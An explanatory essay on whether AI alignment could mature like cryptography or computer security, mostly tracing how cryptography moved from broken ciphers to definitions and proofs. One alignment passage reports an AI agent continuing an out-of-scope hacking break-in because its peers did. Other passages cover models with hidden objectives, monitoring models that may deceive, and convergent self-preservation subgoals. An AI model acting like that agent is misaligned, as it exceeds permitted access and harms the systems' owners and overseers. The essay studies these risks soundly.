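# Cryptography and computer security as models for how AI alignment could mature

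## What would it mean for alignment to mature like cryptography or computer security?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, even when nobody is checking. The field is young, and its researchers disagree about much, including what would count as success. Some of them have looked to two older fields, cryptography and computer security, as models. Cryptography is the study of algorithms that protect information, such as ciphers and digital signatures. Computer security is the broader work of protecting whole systems, including their software, networks and people. Within a few decades, cryptographers moved from clever designs that others kept breaking to definitions and proofs. Security engineers never made that shift for whole systems, but they developed shared lists of known flaws, ways of describing threats, and practices for reporting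 problems.

Alignment mostly concerns trained models, whose behaviour comes from optimisation on data rather than from rules that a designer wrote. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, divide the life of a language model into learning and inference. During learning, developers train a first model on a large body of text, adjust it on labelled examples, and adjust it again using ranked answers. During inference, the finished model takes a query and returns probabilities for the next word or piece of a word. Developers choose the data and the rewards, but they cannot reliably tell from the finished model what it will do in a situation that the training never covered.

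### A field without agreed problems

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn used the word "paradigm" for the shared assumptions researchers use to decide which problems matter and what a solution looks like. Some alignment researchers call their field preparadigmatic, meaning that it has no agreed problems, methods or standards of success. Readers of alignment research often benefit from knowing the author's school of thought first. In a settled field such as complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory computational problems need, a trained reader can place a new result without knowing who wrote it, because results come in a few familiar types.

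Researchers disagree even about what "alignment" means. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three ideals. On the first, a system is aligned if it does what its developers want. On the second, it is misaligned if its outputs create or worsen undesirable trends in society. The third concerns powerful future systems, which would be misaligned if they optimised for undesirable effects in the world and might end up beyond human control. These ideals can conflict. For example, a researcher worried about misinformation will welcome work that stops models from confidently stating falsehoods, but one worried about a takeover may object unless the work comes with specific countermeasures, because it makes the system more competent. Jha and colleagues argue from cases like this one and do not measure how often such conflicts arise,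 but one real conflict is enough to show that the problem is more than loose vocabulary.

Alignment researchers are also divided by method. Reis and La Cava (2025), in *Towards Integrated Alignment*, describe two research communities that have little contact. Behavioural researchers study a model's inputs and outputs, while representational researchers study its internal activity. Many leading developers keep their models' internals closed, so outsiders can often use only behavioural methods.

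### Why cryptography became mathematical and computer security did not

For most of its history, cryptography was a craft. Designers invented ciphers and judged them by how complicated they looked, and then someone broke them. In their widely used textbook, *Introduction to Modern Cryptography*, Katz and Lindell write that cryptographers hope to escape this cycle by defining security precisely, stating any unproved assumption they rely on, and proving that a scheme meets the definition if the assumption holds. The definitions share a general form, in which a scheme is secure if "no adversary of a specified power can achieve a specified break".

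Cryptographers could work this way partly because the things they study are small. An encryption scheme takes a message and a key and returns a scrambled text. Cryptographers can write down everything an attacker may see and what would count as a successful attack.

Computer scientists once hoped to prove all programs correct. Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, recall that in 1984 Tony Hoare described a program as a logical statement of all its permitted behaviours, which could be used to prove a design correct before anybody built it. They say that may be possible in a closed setting, but today's programs take input from people, some of them hostile, and depend on what other programs do across a network. Adi Shamir, a co-inventor of the RSA cipher, called security outside cryptography "a mess" when he accepted the 2002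 Turing Award.

A second obstacle, which more mathematics would not remove, is that nobody can write a single specification of what "security" means, because the goal depends on the setting, as Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) point out in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*. A bank may prefer to lock a customer out when in doubt, but a hospital that blocks access to a patient's records in an emergency has failed in a different way. In this respect, alignment looks more like security than like encryption, at least when the aim is to make a general-purpose assistant behave well everywhere.

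### Locks, burglars and fires

Three terms from these fields are important here, and a front door can illustrate them. An adversary is anyone or anything that searches for a way to make a system fail, such as a burglar at the door or, in a cryptographic proof, an algorithm with stated powers. A threat model describes what is protected, from whom, and what the adversary can see and do. The owner of a flat might want to protect its contents from a passing thief who has ten minutes and a set of picks, can look at the lock from the landing, and has never held the key. A specification is a precise statement of what the system should and should not do. For example, the lock should open to the three keys that came with it and to no others, resist picking for ten minutes, and always open from the inside.

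What both documents leave out matters as much as what they include. This threat model does not cover a thief who breaks a window or a locksmith who kept a copy of the key. Hall and colleagues say that security engineers treat the threat model as part of the specification so that anyone who thinks of a new danger can look up whether the system is supposed to withstand it. They find AI researchers better at stating what their models and definitions guarantee than what falls outside them. Cryptographers add the rule that one may assume limits on an adversary's tools and time but never on his plan, so the owner may not assume that the thief will go for the keyhole.

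If the same door jams during a fire and traps the owner inside, that is a failure of safety rather than security, because nobody attacked it. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish the two by intent, defining safety as avoiding unintended harm and security as withstanding deliberate attack. They give the example of a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can add a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which the recipient recomputes to catch accidental errors. The checksum is useless against an interceptor, who can change the message and compute a matching checksum. To detect that kind of tampering, the sender needs a message authentication code, which nobody can forge without a secret key. The two dangers call for different tools because an interceptor, unlike noise, adapts to the defence.

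By this test, misaligned objectives are a safety problem, since they can cause harm without an outside attacker. Usage varies, though, and the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* also counts malicious use under safety. The line blurs further if a capable model itself searches for ways around its developers' checks. That possibility is behind Eliezer Yudkowsky's appeal for a "security mindset." *Parallels between the AI safety mindset and the security mindset* quotes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on the same idea, comparing the design of smarter-than-human AI to facing an intelligent opponent in cryptography.

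### Two proposed paths

Some proposals would have alignment follow cryptography's example. In their 2026 MIT course, *Cryptography and Machine Learning*, Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan propose to address trust in machine learning as cryptographers would: define the task, model the adversary, define what a trustworthy solution is, build one, and prove that it is trustworthy if a stated assumption holds. The resulting guarantee is good as long as the assumption and the threat model are. Part of the approach's appeal is that if someone breaks a system with a correct proof by means the threat model allows, everyone who relied on the assumption learns that it was false. A proof that no solution can exist is also useful, because researchers then know to weaken the definition, weaken the adversary or find other assumptions. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan acknowledge that the fit is inexact,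 since cryptography has gone from theory to practice while AI is driven by experiment.

Others have argued for the same approach. Villa and colleagues want to apply cryptography's definitions, games and reductions to AI systems. *Provably safe systems* (2023) calls for machine-checkable safety proofs, so that people could rely on a proof even if they did not trust the AI that wrote it. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues, 2025) argues that today's safety training repeats computer security's old cycle of attack and patch, and that developers should build on principled designs from the start.

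The other group would settle for common threat models, standards and working practices like those in computer security. Hall and colleagues recommend that field's disclosure norms, under which a researcher who finds a flaw tells the developer privately and waits to publish so that there is time to fix it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) asks AI companies and governments to share reports of incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities, as other high-risk sectors do, perhaps through a dedicated centre. Reis and La Cava propose a set of such practices for alignment. These practices provide no guarantee, but they help people find failures sooner and let companies learn from each other's failures.

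Cryptography and computer security matured in overlapping ways. Before a new cipher becomes an American standard, its designers publish it in full and the standards agency invites everyone to attack it. Even in cryptography, proofs have not made that kind of scrutiny unnecessary.

### Shimi's argument from an unseen problem

In 2021, the alignment researcher Adam Shimi gave a reason for alignment to borrow from computer science. Most fields can rely on experiment, but he argued that alignment's central problem belonged to a technology, human-level AI, that did not exist. He compared this to having to cure a disease that has not appeared yet, with no patients to examine and no way to run a drug trial. Scientists test their claims against observations, and engineers try a design, see how it fails and try again. Neither method carries over to alignment unchanged. Researchers can experiment on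 toy problems and present-day models, but they must argue separately that these resemble human-level AI, and with a sufficiently dangerous system there might be only one attempt.

Alignment should take ways of reasoning from wherever it can. Shimi thought theoretical computer science was a rich source because its practitioners are good at extracting knowledge from unpromising places. He tried the idea out on three well-known arguments.

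The most developed case concerns convergent subgoals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that very different final goals would lead an intelligent agent to the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. Alex Turner and colleagues proved a version of this for Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of step-by-step choice. If the environment has certain symmetries, then for any goal, most ways of reassigning its rewards among states produce a goal whose best strategy includes such subgoals. Shimi compared this with the smoothed analysis of the simplex algorithm, a method for solving optimisation problems that is fast in practice although its worst-case running time grows exponentially. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained this speed by averaging the running time over small random changes to each input. Slow inputs are so isolated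 that a small change is usually enough to make the algorithm fast. Goals without dangerous subgoals are isolated in a similar way, but they are the ones designers want. The obvious objection, as Shimi noted, is that the theorem does not cover how people actually choose goals for their systems.

His next case was Goodhart's law, the observation that strongly optimising a proxy measure tends to pull it away from what one wanted. A critic may say that the law assumes a fixed objective, whereas human wishes change. Shimi's answer used the idea behind a reduction. If a fixed target is hard to hit, and a moving target is at least as hard, the difficulty carries over. Cryptographic proofs also use reductions, to show that any efficient way of breaking a system would solve a problem that experts believe to be hard. Shimi left open whether the moving target really is harder, but both sides now know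 that this is what they disagree about.

The last was Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that a high level of competence does not by itself produce good goals. Shimi compared it to the known barriers to resolving P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. The barriers show that certain proof techniques cannot settle the question alone. Similarly, anyone who expects an AI system to behave well just because it is clever needs a further argument.

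All three cases are about difficulty, which limits what alignment researchers can take from them. In cryptography, a hard problem protects the defender because the attacker cannot solve it, whereas in Shimi's examples the people who want a well-behaved system face the hard problem themselves. They learn how to reason about cases they cannot test, which is useful, but they do not get a guarantee.

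The premise is also out of date, because researchers now have real cases of misalignment to study. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation group METR classed the incident as a case of misalignment. One of the AI agents involved wrote that the break-in was outside the intended scope, that the task was impossible and that its peers were doing it, and concluded that they should continue. Part of Shimi's worry remains, since studying such cases may not tell researchers enough about far more capable systems.

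### What *Towards Integrated Alignment* takes from cybersecurity

Reis and La Cava start from failures that are already open to study, and they draw on immunology as well as cybersecurity. Their complaint is that a developer who relies on one kind of method leaves the gaps of that method open. These are the main practices they carry over from security:

| In cybersecurity | Proposed counterpart in alignment |
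|---|---|
| Several overlapping layers of defence | Behavioural and representational methods that work together |
| Watching for unusual activity | Watching both a model's behaviour and its internal activity |
| Red teaming, in which testers play the attacker | Adversarial tests, including tests for deception |
| Zero trust: verify every user and device continually | Continued testing after release |
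| Expecting a breach and planning the recovery | Plans for falling back and repairing a misaligned model |
| Shared databases of attack techniques, such as MITRE ATT&CK | An open database of misalignments and exploits |

Above all, they stress that a model should be checked with different methods from those used to align it. They picture a cleaner who turns on the ceiling light, catches the insects in the open and leaves. An inspector using the same light sees no insects, because the remaining ones are under the sofa. Similarly, a developer who trains a model until a detector finds no problems, and then certifies the model with the same detector, will miss any problems that the detector can't find.

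The evidence so far is thin. Reis and La Cava cite an exercise in which four teams audited a model with a hidden objective, and a team that combined behavioural and internal methods found it, but one team's success cannot show that the combination made the difference. They concede that running many methods takes more computing power, raises more false alarms and produces results that are hard to reconcile, and that fundamental differences between the fields limit the analogy. One difference that bears directly on their proposal is that the model being protected may also need to be monitored, whereas in an ordinary network the intruder is separate from the machine being protected.

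### What the comparison has to answer

It is unclear what a definition of alignment would define. Großmann observes that nobody can see an intention directly, and that "intention" may refer to an instruction, a broader goal or a result the user would have endorsed. Unless someone specifies the target beforehand, almost any bad outcome can count as "unintended" afterwards.

A provable defence depends on an assumption, such as that factoring large numbers is hard or that the attacker cannot tamper with a certain part of the computer. According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), it is unclear what a provable defence for AI agents could assume.

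In alignment, the attacker may be an outsider with a malicious prompt or the model itself, or there may be no attacker. A defence that works in one of these cases may not help in the others.

Hall and colleagues describe a market in which users cannot judge the technology, the harm from a failure is hard to see, and companies have little reason to be open about flaws. A developer who spends a year on a proof or discloses an embarrassing incident bears the burden, while much of the benefit goes to competitors and the public.

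## How did cryptography move from broken designs to proofs?

Nineteenth-century officers could rarely tell a good cipher from a bad one, much as buyers of AI systems struggle to judge those systems today. Earlier, in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, writers often defended a cipher by counting its possible keys, the secret settings that sender and recipient share, and arguing that nobody could try them all. A cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another has about 4 × 10²⁶ keys. But a codebreaker doesn't need to try them, because the letter e makes up about 13 percent of English text, so the most common symbol in a long message probably stands for e. Diffie and Hellman wrote in *New Directions in Cryptography* (1976) that codebreakers defeated so many ciphers defended in this way that mathematical proofs of security fell into disrepute. Cryptographers came to trust a cipher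 only after skilled people had attacked it and failed to break it.

In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs complained that French professors were recommending military ciphers that a moderately experienced codebreaker could solve in under an hour. He described a coded dispatch that reached the war ministry one Sunday during the Russo-Turkish war, when the official in charge of ciphers was away. The minister asked his son, a staff officer, to try it without the key, and the son read it within a few hours.

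One of Kerckhoffs's six requirements for a military cipher became a rule for all of cryptography: the system must not depend on secrecy, and it must do no harm if the enemy obtains it. By "the system" he meant the codebooks, tables and machines. Too many people hold these for them to stay secret through a campaign, but correspondents can memorize a key and replace it. Designers who follow this rule, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, assume that the enemy knows everything except the key.

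### Perfect secrecy and its price

The only evidence that a cipher was secure was that it had survived attack, until Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, defined what a cipher should achieve. He began this work in a classified 1945 report, which Diffie (2015) identifies as the root of both Shannon's 1949 paper on secrecy systems and his better-known theory of information.

Shannon compared what an eavesdropper knows before and after seeing the ciphertext, the scrambled message. A cipher has perfect secrecy if, for every message m and every ciphertext c,

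Pr[message is m | ciphertext is c] = Pr[message is m].

In words, the ciphertext leaves the odds exactly where they were. The definition puts no limit on the eavesdropper's computing power.

The one-time pad, invented in the 1920s, meets this definition. Suppose a general sends one bit, 1 for "attack" or 0 for "wait", and the enemy already thinks an attack is 80 percent likely. The general and the recipient share a key bit chosen by tossing a fair coin. If the key is 0, the general sends the message as it is, and if the key is 1, he sends the opposite bit.

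| Message | Key | Ciphertext | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |

If the enemy intercepts a 1, the probability of an attack is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1), or 80 percent. The probability is the same if the enemy intercepts a 0. A longer message needs a fresh key bit for every bit of text. If the general used one key bit twice, the enemy could compare the two ciphertexts and learn whether the two messages were the same.

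No design with perfect secrecy can avoid the long key. Every message must remain possible whatever ciphertext the enemy intercepts, so for each message, some key must turn it into that ciphertext. These keys must all be different, because if one key turned two messages into the same ciphertext, the recipient could not tell which was sent. There must therefore be at least as many keys as messages. The sender and recipient must share all this key material in advance over a secure channel, such as a weekly courier, and every pair of correspondents needs its own supply, which means 499,500 supplies for a network of 1,000 people.

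### Publishing the key

Diffie and Hellman proposed a way to communicate secretly without first sending a key by courier. In a public-key system, each user has an encryption key that anyone may look up and a decryption key that the user keeps secret. Such a system cannot have perfect secrecy, because the encryption key determines the decryption key, and an enemy with unlimited time could search for it. Its security must depend on that search taking too long.

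Diffie and Hellman had no satisfactory public-key cipher yet, but they had a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key in public. Both strangers know a large prime q and a number g. One chooses a secret x and publishes the remainder of gˣ after division by q, and the other does the same with a secret y. Each then raises the other's published number to their own secret power and takes the remainder again, so both get the remainder of gˣʸ. Diffie and Hellman estimated that with 200-bit numbers, each user needed at most 400 multiplications per step, while an eavesdropper using the best method they knew would need about 10³⁰ operations. They could not prove that no better method existed.

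Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman soon devised RSA, a full public-key cipher. The user publishes an exponent s and a number n, the product of two large secret primes, and anyone can encrypt a message m by computing the remainder when mˢ is divided by n. Someone who knows the two primes can easily decrypt the message, but nobody has published an efficient way to do so without them on an ordinary computer.

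### The knapsack system

Ralph Merkle and Hellman's rival system, published in 1978, used the knapsack problem, which is to find the numbers in a list that add up to a given total. The problem is easy if each number exceeds the sum of all those before it, as in 2, 5, 9, 20. To make 31, take 20, then 9, then 2. The designer starts with such a list and disguises it, for example by multiplying each number by 17 and keeping the remainder after division by 41. The result, 34, 3, 30, 12, is the public key. A sender encrypts the bits 1011 by adding the first, third and fourth numbers to get 76. The recipient knows that multiplying by 29 and again keeping the remainder undoes the disguise, so they can turn 76 back into 31 and solve the easy problem.

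The argument for the system's security was that the general knapsack problem is NP-complete, so an efficient method for it would give efficient methods for a huge class of problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. The fastest known algorithm took about 2ⁿᐟ² steps for n numbers, which made n = 100 look safe. The system could also run more than 100 times faster than RSA.

But NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so a problem can be NP-complete even if most instances of it are easy. Diffie and Hellman had pointed this out about the knapsack itself in 1976. The system also used disguised easy instances rather than the general problem. Some researchers worked on this gap. In *On the Security of the Merkle-Hellman Cryptographic Scheme*, Shamir and Zippel (1978) broke a simplified version and suggested ways to strengthen the full one. Shamir even argued in an early report, *The Cryptographic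 Security of Compact Knapsacks (Preliminary Report)*, that under certain assumptions, finding the hidden structure was as hard as solving general knapsacks.

In spring 1982, Shamir announced an efficient attack on almost all instances of the basic system, published as *A Polynomial Time Algorithm for Breaking the Basic Merkle-Hellman Cryptosystem* (1983). Odlyzko's *The Rise and Fall of Knapsack Cryptosystems* explains why the disguise failed. Let M be the secret divisor (41 in the example) and U the secret number that undoes the disguise (29). For each public number a, there is a whole number k such that a × U equals k × M plus the original small private number. This means k/a must be close to U/M. In the example, the four fractions are 24/34, 2/3, 21/30 and 8/12, or about 0.71, 0.67, 0.70 and 0.67, and 29/41 is about 0.71. In a real system with 100 numbers, the fractions for the smallest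 private numbers would agree to about ninety decimal places. So few whole numbers k produce such close agreement that an attacker can find them with an algorithm Hendrik Lenstra had developed for whole-number problems with a fixed number of unknowns. These values of k give an approximation to U/M. The attacker can then decrypt messages with any pair of numbers that has nearly that ratio and turns the public list back into an easy one, even if it isn't the designer's own pair.

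Shamir broke the basic version without solving the general knapsack problem. Ernest Brickell later broke the version that repeats the disguise several times.

### What a hard problem fails to hide

The toy system has another flaw, unrelated to Shamir's attack. Only one of its public numbers, 3, is odd, so anyone can read the second bit of the message by checking whether the total is odd. Odlyzko notes that full-sized knapsack systems leaked a bit of information in a similar way. Nobody found a way to exploit the leak, but experts thought it suspicious.

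*Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker* (1982) is about this kind of leak. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali, then graduate students at Berkeley, compared existing public-key encryption to covering one's face with a handkerchief. Close friends would still recognise the person, and a stranger could still see their height and hair colour. Similarly, a function may be hard to reverse for random numbers but easy for English sentences, or it may hide the message as a whole while giving away parts of it. Their test case was poker over the telephone, where leaking the suit of a single card can spoil the game. Richard Lipton had already found such a leak in an earlier poker scheme by Shamir, Rivest and Adleman.

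Any deterministic public-key scheme, one that always encrypts the same message in the same way, lets an eavesdropper test guesses about the message. An eavesdropper who expects either "yes" or "no" can encrypt both words with the public key and see which result matches the intercepted ciphertext. Basic RSA has this weakness, even if it is hard to reverse.

Hiding even one bit turned out to be difficult. Putting the bit in an agreed position of a long random number and encrypting the whole number may not hide it. With Diffie and Hellman's function, for example, the last bit of the secret exponent is easy to compute from the result, even though nobody knows how to recover the whole exponent efficiently.

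Goldwasser and Micali's solution was to make encryption random. The recipient publishes n, the product of two secret primes, and a number y that has no square root modulo n, meaning that no whole number squared leaves the remainder y on division by n. To encrypt a 0, the sender picks a random x and sends the remainder of x². To encrypt a 1, the sender sends the remainder of yx². With n = 77 and y = 6, a 0 might become 4, 9 or 23, and a 1 might become 24, 54 or 61. The recipient, who knows that 77 is 7 × 11, checks whether the ciphertext is a square modulo 7. Nobody knew an efficient way to tell the two kinds of number apart without the factors, a problem Gauss had discussed in 1801. The recipient must choose a y that gives the same result as a square on a certain quick public test, because otherwise anyone could use that test to tell the 1s from the 0s. The ciphertext is much longer than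 the message, since each bit becomes a number as long as n.

### Semantic security and the guessing game

The journal version, *Probabilistic Encryption* (1984), gave a general definition of security for such schemes. A scheme is semantically secure if an eavesdropper who sees the ciphertext can efficiently compute nothing about the message that he could not efficiently compute without it. Suppose a customer answers "no" to her bank 90 percent of the time. An eavesdropper can guess her answer with 90 percent accuracy without intercepting anything, and seeing the ciphertext must not noticeably improve his accuracy. The same must hold for any other fact about the message, whatever the probabilities of the different messages. This is Shannon's requirement, relaxed to cover only eavesdroppers with limited computing power.

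Checking every possible fact about every possible message would be hopeless, so Goldwasser and Micali also gave a simpler test. Textbooks now usually write it as a game between an adversary and a challenger who runs the scheme:

1. The challenger generates a public and a private key and gives the adversary the public one.
2. The adversary chooses two messages of equal length, m₀ and m₁.
3. The challenger tosses a fair coin to choose b, which is 0 or 1, encrypts m_b and hands over the ciphertext.
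4. The adversary computes whatever it likes and outputs a guess, b′. It wins if b′ = b.

The adversary's advantage is

Adv = |2 × Pr[b′ = b] − 1|.

An adversary that guesses blindly wins half the time and has an advantage of 0, while one that always wins has an advantage of 1. The formula takes the absolute value because an adversary that is always wrong could reverse its answers and always win. A scheme has indistinguishable encryptions if every efficient adversary's advantage is negligible, meaning it shrinks faster than 1/k, 1/k² or 1 over any other fixed power of k as the key length k grows.

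Against a deterministic scheme, the adversary can choose "yes" and "no", padded to equal length, and encrypt "yes" itself. If the result matches the challenger's ciphertext, it answers 0, and otherwise it answers 1. It wins every time, so Pr[b′ = b] = 1 and the advantage is |2 × 1 − 1| = 1, the maximum. Adding ten random bits doesn't help much, because "yes" then has only 1,024 encryptions and the adversary can compute them all. With 128 random bits, an adversary that tries a single encryption wins with probability ½ + 2⁻¹²⁹, for an advantage of 2⁻¹²⁸. The scheme defeats this adversary, but to meet the definition it must defeat every efficient one.

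A cryptosystem passes the game exactly when it is semantically secure. If some adversary could tell m₀ from m₁, then a sender who used only those two messages, equally often, would leak which one was sent. Conversely, Goldwasser and Micali proved that if a ciphertext helped anyone guess some fact about a message, the guesses would have to vary from message to message. By sampling messages, an adversary could find two with noticeably different guesses and use the difference to win. In *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Public-key Cryptosystems*, Sloan (1986) related both definitions to a third by Andrew Yao, and all three turned out to be equivalent, which suggests that they reflect more than one author's preferences.

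The adversary in this game only listens. Later definitions also let it tamper with messages or ask for decryptions.

### Define, assume, prove

Goldwasser and Micali's work has the three parts that Katz and Lindell's textbook teaches as a general method: a definition, an assumption and a proof. The definition is the game, and the assumption is that no efficient algorithm can recognise squares modulo n without knowing the factors of n. The proof is a reduction that turns any adversary who wins the game into such an algorithm.

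The knapsack system was based on a hard problem, but no one had proved that breaking the system required solving it. Its designers also lacked a definition that would have counted the leaked bit as a failure. Bellare (1999), in *Practice-Oriented Provable-Security*, calls the method's usual name, "provable security", somewhat misleading because the central step is often the definition, which involves no proof, and because the proof only transfers trust from a scheme to its building blocks.

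For about a decade, the method had almost no effect on the products people used. Bellare blames inefficient constructions and theorems without usable numbers. Engineers need to know how many messages they may send under one key, and they can't work that out from "polynomial time". Theorists had also ignored block ciphers, the fast algorithms that scramble fixed-size blocks of data. Much of practical cryptography relies on these ciphers, which include the American standard DES.

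In *Practice-Oriented Provable Security and the Social Construction of Cryptography*, Rogaway (2016) recalls arriving at IBM with Bellare from MIT, where they had learned cryptography as a branch of theory. Colleagues asked them about Kerberos, a login system also built at MIT, but without the help of its cryptographers. They found no paper that defined what Kerberos was meant to achieve. One paper explained the design as a play in which a developer keeps proposing protocols and a friend keeps breaking them, until the friend runs out of objections. Rogaway had thought cryptographers were supposed to be ashamed of that approach. He raised his concerns with a leading Kerberos developer, who apparently phoned Micali, who had trained Rogaway, to complain about him.

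In the 1990s, Bellare and Rogaway adapted the method to the tools engineers already had. With Joe Kilian, they studied CBC-MAC, a standard way of using a block cipher to detect tampering with messages. They proved that, for messages of equal length, a forger's chance of success exceeds the weakness of the cipher by at most an amount given by a formula. For AES, the successor to DES, and a billion messages of one kilobyte each, Rogaway puts that amount at 2⁻⁵⁵. For DES, whose blocks are half as long, the formula gives a figure above 1, so the proof guarantees nothing at that volume. In *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption*, Bellare, Desai and colleagues (2000) extended this approach to common ways of encrypting long messages, and found attacks that succeed about as often as their bounds allow.

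Rogaway says that his work with Bellare on login protocols took years to catch on, because theorists found the problem uninteresting and practitioners felt the same about definitions and proofs. An attack by Daniel Bleichenbacher helped to change minds. He showed that an adversary could decrypt messages sent under PKCS#1, a widely used standard for RSA encryption, by submitting altered ciphertexts and watching the response. In 1998, sixteen years after Goldwasser and Micali's first paper, the standard's publisher adopted OAEP, a method by Bellare and Rogaway. OAEP was just as practical and came with a proof that it resisted such attacks, though others later had to repair the proof.

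## How did cryptographers arrive at good definitions of security?

Semantic security protects a message from an attacker who only listens, but an attacker on a real network can also send messages. Over the next two decades, cryptographers kept finding things such an attacker could do that the definitions didn't cover, and they had to revise the definitions each time.

A ciphertext is a string of bits, so anyone who intercepts it can copy it, change it, or send the recipient a made-up string and watch what happens. In *Why Chosen Ciphertext Security Matters*, Shoup (1998) wrote that security engineers tend instead to picture encryption as a secure envelope that only the addressee can open.

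### Changing a bid without reading it

Suppose companies bid for a contract by sending encrypted numbers, and the lowest bid wins. Shoup showed that under basic RSA, a rival can undercut Alice's bid by 10 percent without learning it, because multiplying two RSA ciphertexts multiplies the messages inside them. For example, with n = 77 and a public exponent of 7, Alice encrypts a bid of 40 as the remainder of 40⁷ after division by 77, which is 61. In this arithmetic, 24 acts like nine-tenths, since 24 × 10 leaves a remainder of 9. The rival therefore multiplies 61 by 73, the encryption of 24, and submits the remainder, 64, which decrypts to 36.

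Basic RSA is not semantically secure, but semantically secure schemes can have the same weakness. Dwork and Naor, in *Non-Malleability*, describe a coin toss in which Alice and Bob each encrypt a random bit with a judge's public key. The judge decrypts both bits and announces 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. If they use Goldwasser and Micali's scheme, Bob can fix the outcome without learning either bit. In that scheme, multiplying a ciphertext by the public number y turns an encrypted 0 into an encrypted 1, and the reverse. If Bob does this to Alice's ciphertext and sends the result as his own, his bit is always the opposite of hers, so the judge always announces 1.

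Danny Dolev, Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor ruled out such tricks in *Non-malleable cryptography* (1991). A scheme is non-malleable if no efficient adversary who sees a ciphertext can produce a different ciphertext that encrypts a related message, such as a bid 10 percent lower. Contract bidding was one of their intended applications.

### Asking for decryptions

Non-malleability changed what counts as a break. Other cryptographers were giving the adversary more power.

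Naor and Yung, in *Public-key Cryptosystems Provably Secure against Chosen Ciphertext Attacks* (1990), let the adversary choose ciphertexts and have them decrypted. The adversary then loses this access and must try to break a new ciphertext. Cryptographers called this a lunch-break attack, because it resembles someone using the decryption machine while its owner is out.

This attack can defeat a scheme because of its security proof. In Michael Rabin's scheme, the sender encrypts a number by squaring it modulo n, the product of two secret primes. Rabin proved that recovering whole messages is as hard as factoring n, because anyone who can take square roots modulo n can also factor it. But the decryption machine takes square roots, so an adversary who can use it can factor n. With n = 77, the adversary squares 10, gets 23 and asks for its decryption. The machine might return 45, whose square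 is also 23 modulo 77. The difference between 45 and 10 is 35, which shares the factor 7 with 77, so the adversary has the secret primes. If the machine returns 10 instead, the adversary tries another number. Naor and Yung pointed out that a later scheme by Manuel Blum and Goldwasser was vulnerable for a similar reason.

In Naor and Yung's scheme, the sender encrypts the message under two independent keys and attaches a zero-knowledge proof that both ciphertexts contain the same message. Such a proof convinces the recipient that a claim is true without revealing anything else. The recipient decrypts only if the proof is valid. Because either secret key is enough to answer the adversary's decryption requests, Naor and Yung could prove that the answers don't help the adversary break the encryption under the other key.

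In *Non-Interactive Zero-Knowledge Proof of Knowledge and Chosen Ciphertext Attack* (presented in 1991, published in 1992), Rackoff and Simon called the lunch-break limit artificial, because an attacker may well intercept a message first and look for help afterwards. A definition must forbid only requests to decrypt the target itself. Chosen-ciphertext security therefore uses the same guessing game as semantic security, but also lets the adversary ask for decryptions. It may submit any ciphertexts before it chooses its two messages, and any except the challenger's ciphertext after receiving that ciphertext. In the lunch-break version, it may ask only beforehand.

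The adversary can win this game by altering the bid. It chooses 40 and 50 as its messages, multiplies the challenger's ciphertext by 73 and asks for the decryption of the result, which is allowed because the ciphertext is different. An answer of 36 means the message was 40, and 45 means it was 50. Any scheme that lets people alter messages in this way therefore fails. Dwork and Naor report that non-malleability and semantic security are equivalent under this strongest attack but differ under weaker ones.

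Dolev, Dwork and Naor's scheme met the definition, but Shoup estimated that encrypting one short message with it would produce gigabytes of ciphertext and take trillions of operations. Many people thought the protection was too inefficient to use and that nobody could mount the attack anyway.

### A million questions for a web server

Bleichenbacher's attack on SSL, the protocol that secured web traffic, changed their minds. A browser using SSL chose a secret, padded it according to the PKCS #1 standard and encrypted it with the server's public RSA key. The padded block began with the bytes 0 and 2, followed by random filler and then the secret. After decrypting a block, the server checked its format and sent an error message if the format was wrong.

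Bleichenbacher's *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS #1* (1998) showed that this error message was enough to decrypt a recorded session secret. The attacker multiplies the recorded ciphertext by the encryption of some number r, as the rival did with Alice's bid, and sends the result to the server. The server decrypts it to the remainder of r × m, where m is the original padded block. The format is usually wrong, but if the server accepts it, the attacker knows that the remainder starts with 0 and 2, which places it in a band covering about 1/65,536 of the possible values. Only some values of m are consistent with that, and the attacker uses them to choose the next r. After the early stages, each acceptance cuts the remaining range roughly in half until one value is left.

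Bleichenbacher calculated that the attack would typically take about a million (2²⁰) queries for a 1024-bit key. In tests against his own imitation of a server, it took between 300,000 and 2 million. *Recent Results on PKCS #1* (Bleichenbacher, Kaliski and Staddon, 1998) reported that nobody had yet carried out the attack on an actual system. But real servers did leak the necessary information. Hal Finney examined three for Bleichenbacher, and only one revealed nothing through its error messages.

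Before the attack on SSL servers, people had often dismissed a weakness to chosen-ciphertext attack as theoretical, because no sensible server would decrypt messages for strangers. The SSL servers didn't either, but their error messages revealed one bit per query. The definition of chosen-ciphertext security assumes an adversary who can obtain full decryptions, so any scheme that meets it also resists an adversary who gets only error messages, even if its designers never considered them. In work from 1982, Goldwasser, Micali and Tong had already noticed how valuable an "invalid" reply could be, according to Dwork and Naor.

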